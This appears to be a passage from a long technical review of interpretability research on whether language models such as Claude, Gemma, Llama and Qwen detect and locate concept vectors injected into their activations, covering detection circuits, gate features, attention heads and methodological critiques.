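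If each concept had only one neuron, a reversed bread vector should go undetected, because it makes the bread neuron's input more negative. Yet Claude detected reversed vectors about as often as the originals. Paired neurons, as in the toy example, would explain this, but it is hard to see why a model would learn a neuron that activates when the bread component is unusually low.

A more likely explanation is that a reversed vector points towards other concepts. Macar and colleagues found an axis among Gemma's detected concepts with emotions such as regret and guilt at one end and professions such as surgeons and economists at the other. It was one of three perpendicular axes along which injections in either direction led Gemma to report a thought. Reversing "regret" gives a vector that points partly towards professions, so neurons that respond to professions could detect it. If so, the model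 should name something from the opposite end of the axis. Claude's answers for reversed vectors showed no such pattern. But wrong guesses may be weak evidence of what set off the detector, since Lederman and Mahowald found that models that notice an injection without identifying it tend to guess common, concrete words.

The conjecture also predicts that some kinds of concept will be easier to detect than others, but not which kinds. Claude's success with abstract nouns is surprising if a detector measures distance from the context. A conversation about thoughts and minds is already abstract, so a concrete noun should stand out more.

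Gemma's results fit that reasoning. It was best at detecting concrete, sensory words such as "thunderstorms" and "scorpions", though it never detected "silk" or "mirrors". Macar and colleagues also measured where ordinary prompts fall along the direction that separates detected concepts from missed ones. Prompts about concrete objects averaged +2,661, and prompts about a language model's identity averaged −2,477. Injecting a typical detected concept therefore moves Gemma's activations away from those normal for a conversation about language models. Macar and colleagues instead interpret the direction as a classifier for factual content that the model reuses for introspection, and their data fit both interpretations.

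The contrast between Claude and Gemma may partly reflect how Lindsey scored his trials. When he compared categories, he counted a trial as a success only if the model also named the concept, so abstract nouns may be easier for Claude to name rather than easier to detect. He also left each vector at its natural length, so a category with longer vectors would have received stronger injections.

### What the units might be for

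A detector that developed for some other purpose would already have a signal to read, because an injection leaves a trace even in a network that has learned nothing. Rubin and colleagues injected random vectors into one of nine sentences in networks with random weights, then trained a linear classifier to identify the altered sentence from the activations at a later, untouched token. At strength 8, the classifier was right 31.5 percent of the time just after the last sentence, compared with 11.5 percent without an injection, and 21.5 percent of the time after another 256 tokens. But the classifier learned to read the trace from labelled examples, which a language model doesn't get, so something in ordinary training must have led the model to respond to it.

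One candidate is self-repair, in which later components compensate for an earlier one that researchers have removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures it as the change in a token's logit minus the change in the removed head's direct contribution. If a head contributed 2 and the logit falls by only 1.2 without it, other components have made up 0.8. The effect occurs on ordinary text, but it is incomplete and noisy. A model that compensates for a missing head must in some sense respond to an irregularity, but self-repair raises the same puzzle as injection, since training doesn't normally involve deleting particular heads. According to *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), researchers suspect that one contributor is copy suppression, in which some heads push down a word that earlier layers already favour and that has appeared in the text. This is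 useful in ordinary operation because it stops the model from repeating words too confidently.

Models may also need to tolerate noise in their own activations. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) tests this by slightly rotating an activation vector, keeping its length constant, and measuring how far the residual stream moves several layers later. Small rotations have little effect, and the model is more sensitive in some directions than in others. A layer that cancels an error along *w* has to measure it first, and other components could read that measurement. But this robustness applies to small disturbances, while models report only large ones.

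Some irregularities do occur in training, because text from the internet contains misspellings, missing words and misplaced passages. A model predicts such text better if it can tell that something has gone wrong. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies how models recover from corrupted inputs, including whether a simple classifier can predict their success from intermediate activations. Lindsey makes the related point that tracking how surprising the text has been so far helps a model judge how predictable the next word will be.

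*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines a case closer to injection. Researchers steered models off topic with an added vector, and the models sometimes stopped and returned to the question. During the off-topic stretch, a group of internal units associated with these corrections was 4.4 times as active as in replies that needed no correction. These units may respond to off-topic text, an ability that would be useful in any conversation and requires no access to the model's own state. They remained at about twice their usual activity after the model had returned to the topic, but the vector was still present and the off-topic sentences were still in the text, so either could explain this.

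The simplest possibility is that the model has no units dedicated to detecting abnormality. A neuron that responds to talk of food helps the model predict recipes. It should be inactive in a conversation about neural networks, so any activity there is already a sign that something is out of place. By learning ordinary concepts, such a model would come to monitor many directions, which would explain why it detects concept vectors much more readily than random ones. It would still have to learn to let these neurons suppress its default "no" when someone asks about injected thoughts. That connection probably comes from post-training, since Macar and colleagues found that the upside-down V was much weaker in Gemma's base model.

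## The detection circuit found in Gemma 3 27B

Macar and colleagues looked for such connections in Gemma 3 27B and found a circuit that roughly resembles the toy detector. Hundreds of thousands of units, which they call evidence carriers, become more active as an injection gets stronger. Together, the evidence carriers suppress a much smaller group of units, mostly in later layers, that promote the answer "No". The researchers call these gate features.

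The researchers chose Gemma partly because it did best at the task among open models of similar size, and partly because Google DeepMind has published transcoders for it. They injected each concept vector at layer 37 of 62 and at strength 4, the combination at which Gemma most often both detected the injection and named the concept. The 500 concepts were Lindsey's original 50 plus 450 from 20 categories. Over 100 trials per concept, Gemma reported an injection 38.2 percent of the time, as graded by GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers then searched the 24 layers after layer 37, because whatever turns the injection into a "yes" has to happen there.

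### Narrowing the search to one layer

To find out which layers matter for detection, the researchers removed the response to the injection from each MLP after the injection layer, one at a time, by replacing its output with its average output in clean runs. Detection fell most when they did this at layer 45, from 39.0 to 24.2 percent. The layer-45 MLP was also the most important one when they injected at layer 29. In the reverse test, they copied the outputs of single components from injected runs into clean runs. Only the layer-45 MLP's output raised detection significantly.

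Layer 45 is only part of the mechanism, since Gemma still made more than 60 percent of its usual detections without that layer's response. Testing layers one at a time can also make each layer seem less important than it is if other layers can compensate for its loss.

Attention seemed to matter far less. Replacing the output of an entire attention layer barely changed detection. To test individual heads, the researchers picked the 50 with the strongest estimated influence on the choice between "Yes" and "No". For each head, they trained a linear classifier to separate the concepts that Gemma usually detects from those it usually misses. They did this using the residual stream just before the head added its output, and again just after. On average, the head's output changed the classifier's accuracy by −0.1 ± 0.3 percentage points.

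A head that matters for detection could easily fail this test, because if it passes on the injection equally well for detected and missed concepts, it adds no information for the classifier. Gemma's attention responds to injections in roughly this way. As the injection got stronger, the last token of the prompt attended more to the tokens where the concept was injected and less to the marker at the start of the text. The shift was similar for the 20 concepts with the highest detection rates and the 20 with the lowest. Macar and colleagues say the role of attention remains unclear.

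### Features that promote "No"

Within the MLPs, the researchers worked with transcoder features. Each layer's transcoder has about 262,000 of them. Like a neuron, a feature adds a fixed output direction *d* to the residual stream in proportion to its activity, so its direct effect on the answer is

push towards "Yes" = activity × *d* · (*u*(Yes) − *u*(No))

where *u*(Yes) and *u*(No) are the fixed vectors that produce the two logits. The researchers calculated this at the last token of the prompt, just before Gemma starts its reply, and took the 200 features with the most negative values as candidate gates. These features lie in layers 45 to 61.

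The top candidate is feature 9959 in layer 45 (L45 F9959). In ordinary text, it is most active around an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no" or "a resounding NO", and before negative answers in question-and-answer lists. Another gate, L50 F167, becomes active before the "no" in idioms such as "look no further" and "to no avail". Both appear to be features for predicting a common word, and nothing in these examples suggests that either monitors the model's own state.

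Yet F9959 responds to injections in a consistent way. It is most active when there is no injection, and its activity falls as the injection gets larger, whether the researchers add the concept vector or subtract it. This is the same upside-down V as in the toy example. The correlation between F9959's activity and the size of the injection is −0.851.

To test whether the gates affect the answer, the researchers changed their activity while the model ran. For each feature they added

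(*T* − *F*) *d*

to the MLP's output, where *F* is the feature's current activity and *T* is the activity they wanted it to have. They call one version of this "ablation", which is a confusing name for it. Ablation usually means removing a component, and removing features that promote "No" should make "Yes" more common. Here, *T* is the feature's activity in a run without injection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gate has an activity of 5,000 in a clean run and 2,000 under injection. "Ablating" it adds 3,000 *d* to the stream and so brings back its full push towards "No". The researchers are restoring the gate to see whether the model still reports the injection.

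In tests on 100 randomly chosen concepts with ten trials each, researchers restored the gates to their clean-run activity during injection, in order of rank, and detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. They also did the opposite, giving the gates in clean runs the lower activity they have under injection. Gemma then produced reports of an injected thought on up to 25.1 percent of trials, although nothing had been injected. Lower gate activity alone is therefore enough to produce some of the reports.

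Restoring the gates had a much smaller effect on naming. With "yes" prefilled, Gemma named the concept on 57.7 percent of trials before the intervention and 46.2 percent after it. Most of the information about the concept therefore reaches the answer without passing through the gates, which fits the separate evidence that detection and naming depend on different layers.

The researchers picked the 200 features that push hardest against "Yes", so turning them back up was bound to reduce detection to some extent. The same intervention on the 200 features that push hardest *towards* "Yes" made no meaningful difference. This asymmetry is more informative than the fall in detection, because the selection of features doesn't guarantee it. It suggests that injection produces "Yes" mainly by weakening "No".

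The interventions don't establish that the gates are specific to questions about injected thoughts. The gates' top examples suggest that they promote "No" in many contexts. One could test this by setting the gates to the activity they have under injection, in a run without an injection, and asking whether penguins live at the North Pole. If Gemma then started to say yes, the gates would be suppressing affirmative answers in general, and anything specific to detection would have to lie elsewhere in the model.

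### Could the "No" signal simply be diluted?

Macar and colleagues infer from the upside-down V that earlier features must do part of the work, as in the toy detector, but this leaves out normalisation. Before an MLP reads the residual stream, Gemma rescales the stream to a standard length. Apart from constants, a gate with input direction *w* therefore receives

*w* · (*h* + α*v*) / |*h* + α*v*|

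where *h* is the stream without injection and |…| is the length of a vector. Suppose that the concept vector *v* is perpendicular to both *w* and *h*. The numerator then stays the same whatever α is, while the denominator grows as α moves away from zero in either direction. An injection as long as *h* itself would lower the gate's input by 29 percent. The result is an upside-down V with no detector anywhere. The injected vector takes up more of the stream, and the signal for "No" shrinks along with everything else.

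In Gemma, longer vectors are not easier to detect. If dilution were the main cause, they should be, whatever concept they represent. The gates should also stay low even if earlier features behaved as they do when no vector is added. The experiments on evidence carriers provide direct evidence about this second prediction.

### Hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers

The researchers expected to find features that each respond to departures in one preferred direction and together cover many possible departures. They looked for features that become more active as injection strength rises and whose output direction opposes the input direction of the top gates, so that activity in the feature reduces activity in the gate. They also required each feature's activity to correlate with detection and with correct naming after the prefill.

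About 441,000 features qualified, or 7 percent of all transcoder features in the 24 layers. The number is large partly because the criteria are loose. As stated, they only required the correlations with detection and naming to differ from zero, which is true of almost any feature. About half of all random directions would also point against a given gate. The list therefore probably contains many features that have little to do with detection.

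Some of the highest-ranked carriers are specific to the injected concept. When the researchers inject "granite", a feature for geological terminology becomes active, and "constellations" activates one for astronomical phenomena. Others respond to many unrelated concepts. A feature in layer 41 for interjections and informal transitions is among the top carriers for bread, trees, monuments and constellations, and a feature in layer 38 for words that introduce a direct response is among the top carriers for orchids, trees, monuments and granite. Gemma never detected "monuments", so strong activity in these general-purpose carriers isn't enough to make Gemma report an injection.

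The carriers also don't fit neatly with the idea that each responds to one direction. For another gate, L45 F74631, the paper describes the strongest carriers as becoming more active whether the vector is added or subtracted. A feature that responds directly to the injected direction could not do this, so some carriers may depend on earlier processing.

The researchers changed the carriers' activity in the same ways as the gates':

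| Intervention | 200 gate features | 441,000 evidence carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean activity restored in injected runs: detection | 39.5% → 10.1% | 38.6% → 13.8% |
| Injected activity copied into clean runs: highest detection | 25.1% | about 10.5% |
| Clean activity restored, with prefill: correct naming | 57.7% → 46.2% | 57.7% → 38.3% |

Restoring a few of the top carriers reduced detection only modestly, and it fell gradually as the researchers restored more, so no small group of carriers is necessary for detection. The carriers also matter more than the gates for naming the concept, presumably because many of them represent the concept itself.

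Copying the activity of all 441,000 carriers into clean runs produces surprisingly few reports. If the carriers suppress the gates, and low gate activity is enough to produce a report on a quarter of trials, copying the carriers' activity should produce reports at least that often. Perhaps the injected vector also acts on the gates by routes that bypass the carriers. The transcoders may also miss part of the signal, or the intervention may work poorly when it combines hundreds of thousands of small changes.

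In a more direct experiment, the researchers measured the gate's activity instead of the model's answer. At injection strength 4, F9959's activity was about 1,700 to 2,300 for six example concepts. Restoring all the carriers to their clean values roughly doubled it, to between 3,800 and 5,950, and restoring only the top 5 percent already raised it substantially. As a control, they restored the features with the weakest estimated effect on the gate, which barely changed its activity. This is good evidence against dilution as the main explanation, because the gate recovered even though the injected vector was still in the stream.

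The gate's activity fell less for concepts that Gemma rarely detects, and the researchers suggest that Gemma fails to report these concepts because the carriers don't suppress the gates enough. That is plausible, but F9959 alone predicts detection poorly. Its activity has a correlation of −0.228 with a concept's detection rate, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. It tracks the size of the injection much more closely.

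### Ordinary features in an unusual place

The carriers for geology and astronomy fit the simplest possibility, that a model monitors many directions just by having learned ordinary concepts, without dedicated anomaly units. The interjection features are harder to interpret. People write "oh" and "wow" when something surprises them, so these features might register that something is unexpected. They might also just prepare Gemma's excited style of reply, since its reports of injected thoughts often begin with such words. The short descriptions of the features don't establish what these features do. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the descriptions from the 20 passages that activated each feature most, and they can be too narrow. It described one carrier as responding immediately before "yes", but in at least two of the passages the next word is "no", so that feature may respond whenever an answer is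 due.

Another experiment suggests that something like surprise develops between the injection and the gates. Adding the direction that separates detected concepts from missed ones at layer 37 makes Gemma's replies to ordinary prompts sound more assertive, but no more surprised. The researchers also computed the corresponding direction from the residual stream at layer 45, after several more layers had processed the injection. Adding this direction made the replies sound both more assertive and considerably more surprised. The researchers take this as a sign that the later layers add an anomaly or novelty signal that the concept vectors lack. The surprise could also reflect the wording of Gemma's upcoming reply, because the stream probably already contains some preparation for it by layer 45.

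### Following an injection of bread

The interventions show what happens when researchers change a whole group of features. To see how individual features connect, Macar and colleagues built attribution graphs, which estimate how much of the injection's effect on the answer passes through each feature. The estimate multiplies two rates of change:

contribution = (change in the feature per unit of injection strength) × (change in the answer per unit of the feature)

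A feature scores zero if the injection doesn't change it or if it has no influence on the answer. The rate at which the feature responds to the injection and the rate at which it affects the answer both vary with injection strength, so the researchers add up the product of the two in small steps from zero to full strength and divide by the total change in the answer. If they include every feature at one layer and whatever the features fail to reconstruct, the contributions sum to one.

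The injection for bread had a strength of 6.1. The graph starts at layer 37 with residual stream features from a sparse autoencoder, which splits the stream into interpretable parts much as a transcoder does for an MLP. One of these features responds to food preferences and descriptions of meals, and two others respond to injections of many concepts. All of them feed into evidence carriers in the middle layers, and the paths converge on F9959, the most prominent gate in the graph. As the carriers become more active, F9959 becomes less active and support for "No" falls.

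The researchers regard the graph as independent confirmation of the gate's role. It is partly independent, because the original ranking of the gates ignored how each feature responds to the injection. But both methods use the same transcoders and depend on the feature's influence on the answer, so an error in the transcoders could affect both in the same way.

The MLP in layer 45 again stands out when the contributions are summed by layer, and it was important for most concepts. Attention in layers 39 and 61 also contributed for several concepts, even though replacing whole attention layers had little effect on detection. These results are compatible if the signal passes through attention but can take another route when one attention layer is replaced.

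The paper also describes a more detailed path for bread. It leads from the food feature to one for clauses about a subject's state, then to one for the boundary between a question and its answer, and through several others to a layer-60 feature that is active before affirmative responses. The path comes from a graph in which Gemma was also running with a vector that the researchers had trained to improve its reports. It may not exist in the unmodified model, because with that vector present, F9959 is already suppressed and the contributions shift to the last few layers.

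### Doubts about the method and its reach

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* raises three objections to this work. It points out that transcoders are separately trained approximations, so their features may not match what the model computes. It also criticises using a language model to grade free-form replies and selecting components by a cut-off on attribution scores.

The objection to transcoders applies only partly to the interventions. Gemma's real MLP keeps running, and the researchers add a correction to its output, so errors in the approximation don't replace the model's own computation. Those errors still affect which features are available and how large each correction is. A single transcoder feature could also correspond to a loose collection of neurons that the model never uses as a unit. The localisation to layer 45 and the finding that injecting either of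 two opposite vectors can trigger detection don't have this problem, because neither relied on a transcoder. So the evidence for a nonlinear mechanism that depends heavily on layer 45 is stronger than the evidence for its division into carriers and gates.

The grading could exaggerate some of the effects. The judge is instructed to count an incoherent reply as a failure to detect, so an intervention that merely garbled Gemma's output would appear to reduce detection. The naming results limit how much of the drop garbling can explain, because the judge also counts incoherent completions as naming failures. Restoring the gates cut detection by about three quarters but naming by only a fifth. The gap is narrower for the carriers, where detection fell by almost two thirds and naming by a third.

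The researchers repeated their F9959 analysis for two other gates, L45 F74631 and L50 F167, and found the same pattern: an upside-down V, and higher activity after they restored the carriers. The gates shared some carriers, while other carriers were specific to one gate. Finding the same pattern in all three gates makes the use of a cut-off to choose them less of a concern. But the gates come from the same ranked list in the same model, so the analyses are not independent replications.

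In a comment on the researchers' LessWrong post, Gregory N. Frank compares the circuit to the way models refuse requests. He suggests that post-training may only connect representations the model already has to a particular kind of answer, in which case the model would need no special machinery for introspection. The carriers' ordinary content fits this well. The gates kept their upside-down V when the researchers removed the direction responsible for refusal, which is some evidence that the two behaviours don't share components, though their circuits could still have a similar design.

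Little is known about whether the circuit exists beyond Gemma 3 27B. The researchers tested only the behaviour of Qwen3-235B and OLMo-3.1-32B, and they compared other versions of Gemma using transcoders trained on the standard post-trained version, which may fit the others less well. Smaller models may lack the circuit, since *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) attributes the whole effect in Llama 3.1 8B to a general shift towards "yes".

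Even in Gemma, the circuit may have little to do with states that arise without an experimenter's intervention. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* that a model can often pass injection tests by detecting anomalies, and that this may not help it report signals it has produced naturally. They fine-tuned small models to report quantities such as the activity of a single neuron. In these models, the attention heads that carried natural values overlapped with, but were not identical to, those that carried inserted values. Because the models were specially trained, this result is only suggestive for Gemma. Macar and colleagues call concept injection highly artificial and leave open whether the mechanism generalises to other kinds of introspection.

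Macar and colleagues may also have underestimated the role of attention, which they describe as minor. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* patched 32 heads at a time in three other models, including the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and found groups whose combined output changes whether the model reports an injection. Macar and colleagues examined heads individually or replaced one attention layer at a time. Both tests could miss a group of heads spread over several layers, because the group's remaining heads would still carry the signal.

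## Attention heads that report whether and where a state was changed

Researchers found such groups of heads using a different task, in which they alter a model's activations at one place in the prompt and ask the model which place it was. A push towards "yes" doesn't help, because "yes" is not one of the possible answers. General confusion can make the model less sure of its answer, but can't help it identify the right place. To do better than guessing, the model has to carry information from the altered tokens to the token where it answers. Only attention heads move information between tokens, so they must play some part.

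### Choosing among sentences

Godet had argued that smaller models said "yes" to injections out of confusion. In *Introspection via localization* (2025), he tested whether they could still locate an injection. He showed each model five short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", and started its reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE". The next token was the model's answer. In each trial, he added the same concept vector to every token of one sentence at a time, collecting one answer for each of the five sentences. A model that always answers "3", whether by default or because the vector pushes it towards "3", is therefore right exactly once in five.

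Even models with about a billion parameters scored above 20 percent, and accuracy rose steadily with size. Gemma 3 27B was right 98 percent of the time when Godet injected the vector at layer 18 of 62. That was the best result from a sweep over all the layers and rests on only 50 answers, but luck can't plausibly explain it.

Godet suggests that small models do badly on Lindsey's question because they are biased against saying that they detect something, and that his prefilled "yes" avoids this bias. He may be right, but every run in his test includes an injection, so the test can't show that a model would detect the absence of one.

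A reader of the post worried that the vector might mark a sentence as the answer to any question. Godet then asked the models which sentence they preferred, and accuracy fell to chance. In further controls on Qwen 2.5 14B, another reader asked which sentence was more abstract. The model picked the injected one at least as reliably as when asked about injected thoughts. The vectors came from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so adding a vector may have made the model's representation of the sentence more abstract. If so, the model was answering sensibly about the sentence, and it could use the same information to answer the question about injected thoughts without representing anything about its own activations.

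### Ten sentences and a fading signal

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, gave Llama 3.1 8B a yes-or-no test and a localisation test. In the yes-or-no test, they injected a vector into one sentence and asked whether the model had detected an injected thought there. Without an injection, the logit of "NO" was 3.96 higher than that of "YES". The strongest injection at layer 0 narrowed this gap by 3.19, but it also narrowed the gap by 3.22 on factual questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts differed by only 0.01 on average, so the model's answers showed no sign of detection beyond a general shift towards "YES". This result may not hold for other prompts, because *Introspection or entropy* found differences of several logits between such questions in some models, including a smaller Llama.

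When the same model had to choose which of ten sentences contained the injection, it was right up to 88 percent of the time with the injection at layer 2, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The researchers also injected the same vector into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths so that a preference for either sentence would cancel out. Llama was right up to 83 percent of the time. Both abilities disappeared with injections at later layers, and localisation was at or below chance from layer 11 on.

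To see how the information travels, Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of five sentences at layer 2 and measured which sentence gained the most attention from the final token. In layer 3, the injected sentence gained the most in all 32 heads on every trial. In the last dozen layers, it gained the most in 37 percent of heads on average, compared with 20 percent by chance. The answer took longer to form, and under the logit lens it was right 28 percent of the time at layer 4, 60 percent at layer 12 and 72 percent at layer 20. Meanwhile, the difference between the injected and clean runs along the injected direction shrank from layer to layer.

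Hahami and colleagues conclude that attention heads pick up the disturbance and pass it to the final token, where later layers gradually turn it into an answer. They argue that late injections fail because too few layers remain to do this and because the residual stream recovers before the disturbance can affect the answer. The first reason is more convincing. An injection at layer 20 has fewer layers in which to fade than one at layer 2, so fading should weaken the early injection more. Injection strength may also matter. The researchers used vectors of fixed length, and the residual stream usually grows with depth, so the same vector disturbs later layers less.

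The perfect score in layer 3 is also weaker evidence than it seems. A vector added to a token changes that token's key, so we should expect heads in the next layer to shift their attention. Hahami and colleagues observed the heads but did not intervene on them to test whether the answer depended on them.

### Ten positions or "none"

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* intervenes on the attention heads. Its prompt lists ten labelled words. The researchers inject a concept vector at one of the words or leave the run clean, and the model must answer with a label or "none". They count whichever of these eleven answers has the highest logit at the first output token as the model's answer. The model therefore has no earlier output to use as a clue, and no grader has to interpret a reply.

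The labels were digits, letters or number words. Each set appeared in its normal order and in a shuffled order, where the third word might have the label 8. The table shows averages over these six versions, with the lowest and highest results in parentheses.

| Model | Injected runs: correct position | Clean runs: "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% (44–65%) | 89% (73–97%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% (27–72%) | 63% (13–97%) |
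| Gemma 3 12B | 66% (39–84%) | 88% (50–100%) |

With every set of labels, all three models identified the injected position clearly more often than the 10 percent expected from guessing. Recognising a clean run, with no injection, was sometimes much harder. With shuffled digits, Llama named a position in 26 of the 30 clean prompts, though it still located injections well above chance. Its answers therefore carried some information about where an injection was, but little about whether there had been one.

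These accuracies also come only from the 300 concepts that each model located best, although the researchers used separate prompts for the final test. For comparison, they tested concepts from the bottom of a shortlist of 3,000 words. With ordered digits, accuracy on these concepts was only 1.7 percent for Qwen, 21.0 percent for Llama and 18.3 percent for Gemma.

The injected vectors were also three to six times as long as the token's own activation, so little of the original representation remained. The researchers computed and injected each vector at the same layer, choosing the one that gave the best accuracy. This was layer 3 in Qwen and layer 0, the first, in Llama and Gemma. At layer 0, the last token of "Tell me about bread" has had only one layer of attention through which to receive anything about bread, so the resulting vector may capture the word's meaning much less fully than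 Lindsey's vectors did.

In one of two controls for simpler explanations, the researchers replaced a word in the list with the concept word and injected nothing. The models picked the replaced word only 1 to 11 percent of the time, with no consistent difference from a randomly chosen word, so an odd word in the list is not enough to explain their answers when a concept is injected.

In the other control, the researchers injected random vectors, which the models failed to locate. The models also named a position about as rarely as they did in clean runs: 3.4 percent of the time compared with 3.3 in Qwen, 24.9 compared with 30.0 in Llama, and 4.6 compared with 6.7 in Gemma. This is good evidence against general confusion, because confusion should make every answer other than "none" more likely. The researchers go too far when they also take it as evidence against a generic anomaly detector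 and conclude that the mechanism responds to what they injected rather than to the mere presence of a change. A detector that covers only some directions would also miss most random vectors, and in Qwen the comparison concepts did hardly better than random ones.

### Finding the heads that matter

The researchers first examined the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. In the middle layers, injected runs in which the model would answer "none" already differed from those in which it would name a position, but runs with injections at different positions still largely overlapped. These positions then separated within a single layer (24 in Qwen, 17 in Llama and 29 in Gemma). This suggested searching the layers before it for heads that influence *whether* the model reports a change, and the layer itself for heads that influence *where* the model reports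 it.

To find the "whether" heads, the researchers patched heads in groups, which can find heads that work together and that testing one at a time might miss. They gave each head in the middle layers a score and patched the outputs of the 32 highest-scoring heads from an injected run into a clean one. They then adjusted the scores, using the same kind of gradient method that trains neural networks, to make the model prefer naming a position. A separate search looked for 32 heads whose clean outputs, when patched into an injected run, made the model prefer "none". The two groups share 16 to 18 heads in each model.

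The researchers call these gate heads. Gate heads promote the report of an injection when they carry the injected signal. The similarly named gate features in Gemma 3 27B have the opposite effect, because they promote "No" and have to be suppressed before the model reports an injection.

The next table shows how often the models named any position, right or wrong. It also includes the router heads, which help select the position.

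| Run | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Clean, with gate outputs from an injected run | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |
| Injected | 62.3% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
| Injected, with clean gate outputs | 18.5% | 39.3% | 19.3% |
| Injected, with clean gate outputs and router outputs from an injected run | 23.7% | 46.1% | 26.3% |

The outputs of the gate heads alone can make a model report a change that nobody made. Without the injected signal in those outputs, reports fall most of the way to the clean level. The researchers selected the heads using only ordered digits, but the effect carried over to all the other labels. The 32 gate heads are only 3 to 4 percent of each model's heads, but they are a quarter of those in the layers searched in Llama and Gemma. Patching any 32 heads in these layers could change the answer, so the researchers also patched random groups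 of 32 from the same layers and found smaller effects.

To find the router heads, they restored the clean output of one head at a time in injected runs and measured how often the model still named the correct position. Restoring most heads barely changed this rate. The largest drops came from two heads in Qwen, one in Llama and two in Gemma, all in the layer where the positions separate.

During injected runs, the router heads attend more to the token after the injected one, rather than to the injected token. The researchers did not inject anything at that next token, so earlier heads must have copied the signal there. This may help explain why Hahami and colleagues found that late injections failed in Llama 3.1 8B, which both groups studied. Its gate heads are in layers 13 to 16 and its router head is in layer 17. An injection at layer 17 or later comes too late to affect any of these heads,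 and one at layer 11 or 14 leaves few layers for the copying that must happen first.

The researchers then forced the router heads to attend to the token after a different word. Qwen named that word on 63 percent of trials and the injected one on 2 percent. For Llama the figures were 70 and 4 percent. Gemma named the different word on only 36 percent of trials and still named the injected one on 28 percent, so it must have other ways of carrying the position to the answer.

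To separate the two roles, they patched outputs from both groups into the same clean run, taking each group's outputs from a run with a different injection. For example, the gate outputs might come from a run with an injection at word 2 and the router outputs from a run with an injection at word 7. Qwen, Llama and Gemma named the injection position from the router heads' run on 38.0, 37.8 and 40.1 percent of trials, and the position from the gate heads' run on only 2.9, 3.2 and 4.9 percent. Most of the remaining answers in Qwen and Gemma were "none", while Llama named one of the other eight positions on about a third of all trials.

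The gate heads seem to exert part of their influence through the router heads. When the researchers held Gemma's router heads at their clean outputs, the gate heads raised its position reports to only 42.7 percent, instead of 62.6 percent. The researchers compare router heads to retrieval heads, which find a relevant item in a long text. The models may therefore be using an ordinary lookup mechanism on an unusual kind of item.

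### Why some concepts are easier to locate

A concept could be easy to locate because its vector causes a larger change in what the gate heads receive, or because the heads are better at reading that change. The comparison group makes it possible to test these two explanations.

A head's attention to a token depends on the product of a query and a key. An injection can change the token's key *k*, the final token's query *q*, or both:

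change in score = (*q* · Δ*k* + Δ*q* · *k*) / √*d*

Here *q* is the query in the injected run, *k* is the key in the clean run, and Δ marks the difference between the two runs. The altered keys mattered more than the altered query in all three models. In Gemma, removing the part that comes from the altered keys lowered accuracy from 83.7 to 58.2 percent, while removing the part from the altered query lowered it only to 83.1. The difference was smaller in the other two models.

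The product *q* · Δ*k* depends on the length of the change and on its angle to the query. Suppose the query has length 1 and two injections each add a vector of length 10 to a key. If one change is at 60 degrees to the query and the other at 80 degrees, the products are 5 and about 1.7.

The researchers used a singular value decomposition to separate size from alignment. It splits the changes across all ten positions into independent patterns and ranks them by size. The table compares well-located concepts with the comparison group, and a value of 1.5 means the average was 1.5 times as large for the well-located concepts.

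| Model | Size of the largest key-change pattern | How strongly the query reads it | Score change at the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.22 | 1.80 | 5.31 |
| Llama | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.76 |
| Gemma | 1.14 | 1.55 | 2.34 |

The effect on the score is larger than one would expect from the first two columns, because the response to well-located concepts also falls more consistently on the correct token. In Qwen, the average score change at the correct token was 1.70 for well-located concepts and 0.32 for the others. Softmax magnifies this difference. Compared with a token whose score stays the same, a change of 1.70 multiplies the attention weight by about 5.5, and a change of 0.32 by 1.4.

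The values that the heads copy follow the same pattern. Changes in them were at most 1.22 times as large for well-located concepts, but up to 3.85 times as well aligned with the heads' attention. Removing the five largest patterns of value change from the gate heads' output lowered accuracy from 48.3 to 5.1 percent in Qwen and from 83.7 to 13.5 percent in Gemma. In Llama, accuracy fell only from 69.3 to 57.4 percent, so the gate heads account for much less of that model's performance.

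Detection in Gemma 3 27B also depended little on the length of the concept vector, which fits this result. But large differences in size were unlikely, because every injection had the same length relative to the activation it altered. The analysis also doesn't establish that the gate heads themselves are responsible for the better reading. The signal passes through at least 12 layers before it reaches them, and those layers may turn only some concepts into a form that the heads can read.

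### Attention heads or MLPs?

These results appear to conflict with *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, in which Macar and colleagues found no critical attention head in Gemma 3 27B. Detection in that model depended most on the MLP in layer 45. In Gemma 3 12B, however, 32 heads largely control whether the model reports a change. Testing heads singly rather than in groups may explain part of the difference, but where the injection was made probably matters more. Neither team tested this explanation.

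In the localisation task, the injected word is in the middle of the prompt and the answer comes at the end, so attention has to carry the signal between them. The researchers give this as their reason for studying heads, and they leave open what MLPs do with the signal at each position. Macar and colleagues followed Lindsey, who injects the vector from the question through the model's reply. If their injection covers the same span, the vector is already in the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, where they measured the gate features, and an MLP can respond to it there without attention.

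The injection layer may also matter. Gemma 3 12B has its gate and router heads in layers 21 to 29 of 48, and the same relative depth in Gemma 3 27B would be roughly layers 27 to 37 of 62. Macar and colleagues injected at layer 37 in most of their experiments and studied the layers after it. If the larger model has similar heads at a similar depth, they would have run too early to respond to the injection. Macar and colleagues also tried injecting at layer 29, which would let some of these heads respond, and the layer-45 MLP still mattered most, as one might expect if the last token contained the vector anyway.

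The heads and the MLP could therefore be parts of one process, in which attention brings the signal to the last token and MLPs there convert it into a report. The conversion can apparently fail even when the signal arrives. In experiments by Hahami and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B located injections well, but its yes-or-no answers showed only a general shift.

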